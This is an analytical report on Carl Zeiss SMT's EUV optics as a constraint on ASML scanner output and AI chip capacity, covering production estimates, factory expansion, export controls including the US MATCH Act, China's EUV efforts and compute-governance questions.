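According to Kandek's (2026) notes on the interview, a gigawatt of these processors takes about 55,000 wafers from a 3 nm process, 6,000 from a 5 nm process and 170,000 wafers of memory chips. The layers that need EUV add up to about 2 million passes through a scanner. Patel estimates that this would keep 3.5 scanners busy for a year, so one scanner would process enough wafers for about 0.29 gigawatts a year. If we assume, for illustration, that each processor accounts for 2 kilowatts, including its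 share of memory, networking and cooling, that is about 140,000 processors.

The estimate depends heavily on how fast the scanners run. Two million passes a year on 3.5 scanners come to about 570,000 per scanner, or 65 an hour around the clock. At ASML's top speed of 230 an hour, a single scanner that never stopped could do all 2 million. No factory achieves this, because scanners need maintenance and sometimes wait for wafers, and some layers need more light than the speed rating assumes. But a chipmaker whose scanners averaged 100 wafers an hour would need only 2.3 scanners per gigawatt. The estimate also depends on memory, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of the wafers. A processor with less memory would need fewer passes.

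Kandek's notes put the number of EUV scanners in use at about 300. On Patel's estimate, they could make enough chips for about 86 gigawatts a year if they all made only AI chips. Adding a gigawatt a week, as OpenAI hopes to do, would take 182 scanners, nearly three years of ASML's output at the 2026 rate. According to the notes, ASML is expected to ship a little over 100 scanners a year by 2030, which would allow about 200 gigawatts a year. ASML could now reach that shipment rate in 2028.

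Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* builds on Patel's estimate but differs on the bottleneck. It assumes about 700 EUV machines by 2031, which could in theory make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards. Yet it expects the world's AI capacity to grow only from about 30 gigawatts to 370, because other things, such as high-bandwidth memory, will run short first. AI would then need about two-fifths of what the scanners can print, leaving the rest for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, which the theoretical figure excludes. Whether the scanners become the main constraint therefore depends largely on how much capacity those products use.

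In either case, a shortage of new optics would slow growth but leave most existing production unaffected, because installed scanners would keep working as long as they got spare parts. If Zeiss SMT could not support the second 30 percent increase in time and ASML built 85 Low-NA scanners in 2028 instead of 110, the 25 missing scanners could have made chips for about 7 gigawatts a year. By then there should be around 550 scanners worldwide, enough for about 157 gigawatts a year if all of them were used for AI chips, so the loss would be less than 5 percent. The loss would grow if the shortage lasted several years.

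### What Zeiss SMT is building

Zeiss SMT broke ground on its expansion in Oberkochen in May 2022. The project will add about 25,000 square metres for production and related work. ZEISS describes it as part of the largest ramp-up in the company's history, with six construction projects running in parallel on the site.

In July 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reported that staff were moving into the first completed building. It was an office building, according to ZEISS (2026), and a company restaurant was due to open next. The remaining buildings will follow in stages, but Zeiss gave no dates. The offices may free some space elsewhere on the site, but they add no mirror-polishing capacity themselves. Four years after the groundbreaking, Zeiss had not announced the opening of a new production hall there.

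The new factory in Wetzlar should mainly help ASML make more DUV immersion scanners. Construction began on 29 March 2023, and ZEISS (2023) planned more than 12,000 square metres of low-vibration space for optics, coating and assembly. ZEISS (2024) said that about 150 employees would make DUV lithography systems and other products there. The building reached its full height in June 2024 but was still under construction in July 2026. It will help EUV production only if it takes over work that now occupies space or staff in Oberkochen.

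The growth in the holding company's non-current assets is better evidence than the office building that Zeiss SMT is expanding. These assets, which include buildings and machinery, rose 63 percent in the year to September 2025, from €1.93 billion to €3.14 billion. That suggests heavy spending, and some of it may have gone into equipment for existing halls, which would add capacity sooner than a new building.

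### Why floor space does not make mirrors faster

Tom's Hardware points out that extra floor space shortens none of the steps in making a High-NA mirror. This is true, but floor space still helps, because Zeiss SMT can work on more mirrors at once. The number in progress is

$$N = r \cdot t$$

where r is the number of mirrors finished per year and t is the time each one takes, in years. A Low-NA scanner has six projection mirrors, so 65 scanners need 390 a year and 110 scanners need 660. If each mirror took six months, Zeiss SMT would have 195 in progress at any time for the first target and 330 for the second. (The six months are an example, as Zeiss does not publish the real figure for Low-NA.) The illuminators, the High-NA optics and spare parts come on top.

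Each of those mirrors also needs machine time and skilled staff at every step, and the slowest step limits output. A shortage of measuring machines, for example, would hold up production however large the hall was. Once a new hall is equipped and staffed, its first mirrors still take as long to make as any others. A High-NA mirror takes about a year, so Zeiss SMT has to start in 2027 on mirrors for optics it wants to deliver in 2028.

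ASML can speed up its own part of the work more easily. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July 2026 that it was cutting the time to build a scanner from around 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to Tom's Hardware. This would raise each assembly bay's output from 2.4 scanners a year to about 3.4, giving ASML enough assembly capacity for the 30 percent increase in 2027 without new bays. But it would not speed up mirror production, and bays would stand empty if Zeiss SMT could not supply optical columns fast enough.

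### Can Zeiss SMT keep up?

Zeiss SMT's chief executive, Frank Rohmund, told Bloomberg in August 2026 that he was confident the company could meet the high demand for its products. Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026), which carries a Dutch agency report on the interview, adds that Zeiss SMT says it can expand further if necessary.

Rohmund's statement does not necessarily contradict ASML's. He spoke two months before Fouquet announced that planned supply would fall short, and may have had the July targets in mind. Zeiss SMT could deliver every optical column ASML had ordered for 2027 even if chipmakers wanted more scanners than ASML had planned to build. Rohmund also had reason to reassure customers, while ASML has reason to warn its shareholders. His confidence is plausible for the 85 scanners planned for 2027, since work on many of their mirrors must already have begun. It is harder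 to judge for 110 or more, which may depend on halls with no announced opening date.

Zeiss's financial results do not show whether Zeiss SMT's capacity is limiting ASML's output. Revenue at Zeiss SMT rose 23 percent to €5.06 billion in the financial year to September 2025. *ZEISS Halbjahreszahlen* (2026) gives revenue for the whole group as €5.84 billion in the six months to 31 March 2026, only 1 percent more than a year earlier. LKZ's *Zeiss* (2026) reported in June that the chip business was still growing but that demand for eyeglass lenses and medical technology was weak. Zeiss does not appear to have published results for the full year to September 2026 by early December.

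Neither company publishes how many optical columns Zeiss SMT makes in a year, which would be the most useful number. They also do not disclose how the work divides between EUV and DUV, or how much of the new space in Oberkochen is for EUV mirrors. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the shortfall in 2027 will come from Zeiss SMT, ASML's own factories or another of ASML's 5,100 suppliers.

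## Export controls and the chokepoint argument, 2019 to 2026

Chipmakers receive Zeiss SMT's EUV optics only as part of ASML's scanners, and ASML has never shipped an EUV scanner to China. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the export of one to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The Trump administration pressed the Dutch to stop the sale, and they did not renew the licence when it expired in 2019.

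China could still buy DUV scanners, and controls on those came later. In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's newer immersion models. The United States then extended its rules to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when bound for advanced Chinese factories. It claimed jurisdiction because the machines contain American parts, and it set the minimum share of such parts at zero. In September 2024 the Dutch added both models to their list, which moved the licensing decision from Washington to The Hague.

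### Which government licenses what

EU countries share a list of goods with both civil and military uses, and each country can add items of its own. A company needs a licence from its own government to send listed goods outside the EU, but usually not to send them to another member state.

| Shipment | Route | Who licenses it |
|---|---|---|
| Optics for new scanners | Germany to the Netherlands | Normally nobody |
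| EUV and immersion DUV scanners | Netherlands to China | The Dutch government |
| Spare parts for scanners | Netherlands to China | The Dutch government for listed parts, the US for American ones |
| Zeiss SMT's own products | Germany to China | The German government, for listed products |

Germany has no routine say over where a scanner with Zeiss optics ends up, because it decides only about goods that leave the EU directly from Germany. The United States can impose its own controls as well, since its rules also cover some foreign goods that contain American parts or are made with American technology.

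In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that the United States had asked Germany to have Zeiss stop shipping chipmaking components to China. Germany did not commit to doing so. *A Chip War Made in Germany?* (Germann, Rolf and colleagues, 2024) dates the talks to at least 2023 and notes that they had produced no formal deal, unlike US talks with the Netherlands and Japan. Since ASML is the only buyer of Zeiss SMT's optical columns, the United States may have been thinking of replacement parts and of the equipment that Zeiss SMT sells under its own name.

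### The tools Zeiss SMT sells directly

A defect on a photomask repeats in every field the scanner prints, so mask makers have to find and repair defects before the mask goes into use. On an EUV mask, the worst defects can be almost invisible. If a speck of dirt lies under the multilayer coating, the layers above it bulge slightly. Light reflected from a bulge of height h travels 2h less than light from the surrounding surface, which shifts its phase by

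$$\Delta\phi = 360^\circ \cdot \frac{2h}{\lambda}$$

A bulge one nanometre high shifts the phase of reflected light by 53 degrees at a wavelength of 13.5 nm, but by less than 4 degrees at 193 nm. If the bulge is 3.4 nm high, the EUV light it reflects is exactly out of step with the light from its surroundings and can leave a dark spot on the wafer. DUV light also barely enters the coating, and an electron microscope mostly images the surface. A mask maker therefore needs 13.5 nm light to find out whether such a defect will print.

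Zeiss SMT's AIMS EUV imitates a scanner. It lights a small patch of the mask at the same wavelength and angles, and collects the same cone of reflected light, which for a Low-NA scanner has an NA of 0.33/4, or about 0.08. But it magnifies the image onto a camera instead of shrinking it onto a wafer, so engineers can see what the scanner would print, and check a repair, without exposing a wafer. The optics are much easier to make than a scanner's because the NA is low and the field is tiny.

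Another machine, MeRiT, makes the repairs. It releases a gas over the defect and aims a fine electron beam there, which makes the gas react with the surface where the beam hits. One kind of gas removes surplus material, and another adds missing material. MeRiT can fix the pattern on top of an EUV mask but cannot reach a speck under the coating. Engineers can sometimes compensate for such a speck by trimming the pattern around it.

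PROVE measures whether the features on a mask are where the design puts them. It uses 193 nm light, which is enough because it only has to locate the edges of the pattern. The scanner shrinks placement errors along with the pattern, so an error of 1 nm on the mask becomes 0.25 nm on the wafer, which still matters when dozens of layers have to line up.

Zeiss SMT has more competition in mask tools than in scanner optics. KLA, an American company, sells machines that measure feature placement and others that search whole masks for defects. Lasertec of Japan makes machines that use 13.5 nm light to search EUV masks for defects. Bruker sells repair tools that scrape defects away with a fine tip. Zeiss SMT's position is strongest in AIMS EUV, which for years had no commercial rival.

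Tools for DUV masks are probably more useful to China today than tools for EUV masks. A factory that splits one layer across several DUV exposures needs several closely matched masks, and machines like PROVE check how well they match. AIMS EUV is of little use to a country without EUV scanners, unless it is trying to build one.

### The MATCH Act

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give Washington a say over both ASML and Zeiss SMT. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced it on 2 April 2026. Allies that make key chipmaking equipment would have 150 days to match US controls on China, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. After that, US agencies would have to apply American rules to equipment and components from any country that had not complied.

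The United States could block shipments of ASML's equipment by claiming authority over the equipment itself or by restricting the American parts it needs. Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, makes light sources for its scanners, so the United States could stop many shipments without Germany's help.

The bill covers all DUV immersion scanners, however accurately they align one layer with the next. It would also end servicing at advanced Chinese factories. Existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK hynix, would be exempt.

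The bill would probably cover Zeiss SMT directly, because the definition of key equipment includes components that no Chinese company makes in high volume and at comparable quality, which describes its optics well. Germany would then count as an allied supplier country even though it makes no scanners. US authority would still require a link to American technology, but any American content would be enough, as would a chip presumably made with American equipment. A complete illuminator, with its sensors and motors, would almost certainly meet this test, though a bare mirror might not.

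The bill also bars such goods from every site of any Chinese chip equipment maker. Zeiss SMT could not supply optics to Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main scanner company, even for older types of machine. This clause may matter most for optics, because a scanner maker is the only kind of customer in China that would want a complete set.

Baumgartner offered a softer version for the House's annual defence bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) allows 240 days, and it requires licences for servicing without telling officials to refuse them. But it is more explicit about components. US agencies would have to assess whether particular parts are chokepoints, and the examples include optics and lasers. They would also have to write to the chief executives of companies that make such parts in allied countries, probably including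 Zeiss SMT and Trumpf, to explain the new rules and the penalties.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the original bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. In July, *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, carried a report that senior senators planned to include the bill in their own defence bill. Congress was still negotiating over this in late November, and press reports again gave the deadline for allies as 150 days.

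Reiners (2026) writes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the bill looked unlikely to pass until a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China weakened Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had been the most influential voice for lenient controls. Reiners adds that the White House would have discretion over how strictly to apply the law, and that President Trump wants good relations with China. If the bill passes, ASML and Zeiss SMT might therefore see little change at first, but a later president could enforce it in full.

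### Opposition from the Netherlands, Germany and Zeiss

The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far". He said that if it passed, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

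Four days later, at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany backed the Dutch position, as did France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO, also includes a warning from Zeiss that the measures would burden European technology companies disproportionately and could disrupt chip supply chains. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in showing the allies divided, but the Dutch statements are consistent with its account.

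In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). By 7 December Sjoerdsma was preparing an urgent trip to Washington. The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) describes the trip as a last-minute effort.

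German companies resisted US controls well before this bill. Germann and colleagues studied Siemens, Merck and the toolmaker SÜSS MicroTec, and found that all three delayed compliance. Some waited for a direct order from US officials, and others moved operations to reduce their legal exposure. To explain the delays, Germann and colleagues point to the companies' ties with the German car industry, which depends heavily on China and would suffer if Beijing retaliated. Direct sales to China explain little, because they were a modest share of revenue in at least two of the three cases.

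Zeiss was not one of the three, and the explanation fits Zeiss SMT less well. Zeiss SMT is exposed to China mainly through ASML, which earned 33 percent of its €32.7 billion revenue there in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A ban on immersion scanners would reduce the need for lenses just as Zeiss SMT finishes a factory in Wetzlar meant to help make more of them. Other customers might buy some of the scanners, since ASML expects demand to exceed supply. Even so, Zeiss SMT has a commercial reason, unrelated to cars, to oppose the bill.

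### What makes a company a chokepoint

Saif Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson surveyed the semiconductor supply chain in 2021 for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for steps where China had little or no capacity and a few companies in allied countries dominated. Germann and colleagues take 11 German companies from the survey, including Zeiss, which is listed both as a supplier to ASML and as one of the few makers of the tools China needs to inspect wafers and photomasks.

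In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI, arguing that governments can steer it more easily through computing hardware than through data or algorithms. This is because large data centres are hard to hide, chips can be counted, owners can stop others from using them, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Governments could use these features to see who is building powerful AI, decide who gets computing power, or enforce rules.

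Carl Zeiss SMT looks like an ideal chokepoint because it is the sole supplier of optics for ASML's EUV machines. How well controls on those optics work depends on whether they are meant to keep chips from one country or to slow production everywhere.

### Keeping advanced chips from China

A ban on EUV optics would add almost nothing to the ban on EUV scanners. The optics matter more as a barrier to China building its own scanner, because a country that cannot buy the machine has to make its own mirrors.

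China can make advanced chips without EUV. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7 nm-class processor that SMIC had made on DUV scanners, and Chinese companies make AI processors in the same way. This method takes extra exposures, so the controls still limit how many of these chips China can make and raise their cost. China already owns many of the tools covered by the MATCH Act, so Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, overstated the case when he said that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips".

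The argument has moved to servicing. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV scanners for three years of expansion, which would blunt a ban on new sales. But it expects yields at Chinese factories to decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. A servicing ban would also stop the supply of replacement optics, so it would use the dependence on Zeiss SMT in a way that a sales ban does not.

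ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a complete servicing ban could cost the company 14 to 15 percent of its revenue. China might also retaliate, as it did in 2025, when the rare-earth export controls it imposed in a dispute with the United States hit European companies. And Chinese engineers would learn a good deal about the machines from having to keep them running on their own.

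Dassen also argues that limits on sales make Chinese companies build their own tools faster. ASML profits from those sales, but China's EUV project gives his argument some support. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV scanner early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

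Optics were one of the main obstacles. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics had found a way to bring EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the system still needed a lot of refinement. Directing light through a set of mirrors is much easier than forming a sharp image over a full field. Zeiss took a little over a decade to progress from the first to the second, with experienced partners and a customer waiting. China may need less time because it has far more money to spend and knows that the design works. But it still has to learn to measure mirrors to within a fraction of an atom's width, which it can't learn by taking apart an old DUV scanner.

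One shortcut to making EUV optics would be to hire people who already know how. Bits&Chips' *WSJ*, a short item based on a Wall Street Journal report, describes how headhunters for Huawei bombarded key staff at Zeiss SMT and Trumpf with job offers. None of them accepted, but German authorities opened an investigation because they feared leaks. ASML said it had not noticed unusual recruitment. Export licences offer limited protection against this, since engineers who change jobs take their skills with them. But a single recruit could not bring the whole process, which depends on specialists in coating, polishing and measurement and on machines that Zeiss SMT built for itself.

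The controls may therefore be delaying China while giving it a stronger reason to catch up. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2019, so it would probably have pursued EUV anyway, though perhaps with less urgency.

### Slowing production everywhere

Limiting the supply of optics would be a very gradual way to slow AI's growth worldwide, which some people who worry about AI would like to do. If ASML stayed at 65 Low-NA scanners a year instead of reaching 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, the world would have 65 fewer by the end of 2028, about 12 percent of the roughly 550 otherwise expected. Chipmakers could make up part of the difference by using a larger share of their scanners for AI chips.

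Over a decade the effect would be much larger, but so would the incentive to find a substitute. The Netherlands would also be a better place than Germany to set such a limit, because it already licenses exports of finished scanners. Germany would have to restrict trade within the EU, which the treaties allow only on narrow grounds such as public security. A limit set by either government would hold back chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, all friendly countries.

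### Accident and sabotage

An accident at Zeiss SMT could limit production of EUV scanners even if no government restricted it. In January 2022 a fire damaged part of an ASML factory in Berlin that makes the clamps holding wafers in the scanners. ASML worked around the damage and kept to its production plan for the year. A similar fire at Zeiss's site in Oberkochen could be much harder to recover from, because ASML has no other source of optics and nobody sells the machines that measure the mirrors.

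This is a weakness for everyone who relies on the optics, and no government gains leverage from it. Stockpiling finished mirrors and adding a second measuring site would reduce the risk, but both would cost money and tie up equipment that Zeiss SMT needs to meet demand.

### Counting the machines

An agreement to limit AI computing would need a way to check what each side could produce. EUV scanners are easy to count because there are only a few hundred, each weighs many tons, and ASML installs and services them. Zeiss SMT's deliveries could provide an independent check on ASML's figures. If Zeiss shipped 65 optical columns and ASML reported 60 scanners, inspectors could ask about the other five.

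Counting scanners would show only the maximum possible chip production. By Patel's estimate of 0.29 gigawatts per scanner, 65 new scanners could add up to 19 gigawatts of AI chips a year, but they might print phone processors instead. A faster scanner model also raises that maximum without changing the count. Inspectors would also need data from the chip factories.

A count of scanners based on Zeiss SMT and ASML would also miss any that China built with its own optics, and DUV scanners that make AI chips through multiple patterning. The count would be most reliable for TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix and Intel, whose governments could already ask them how many scanners they have.
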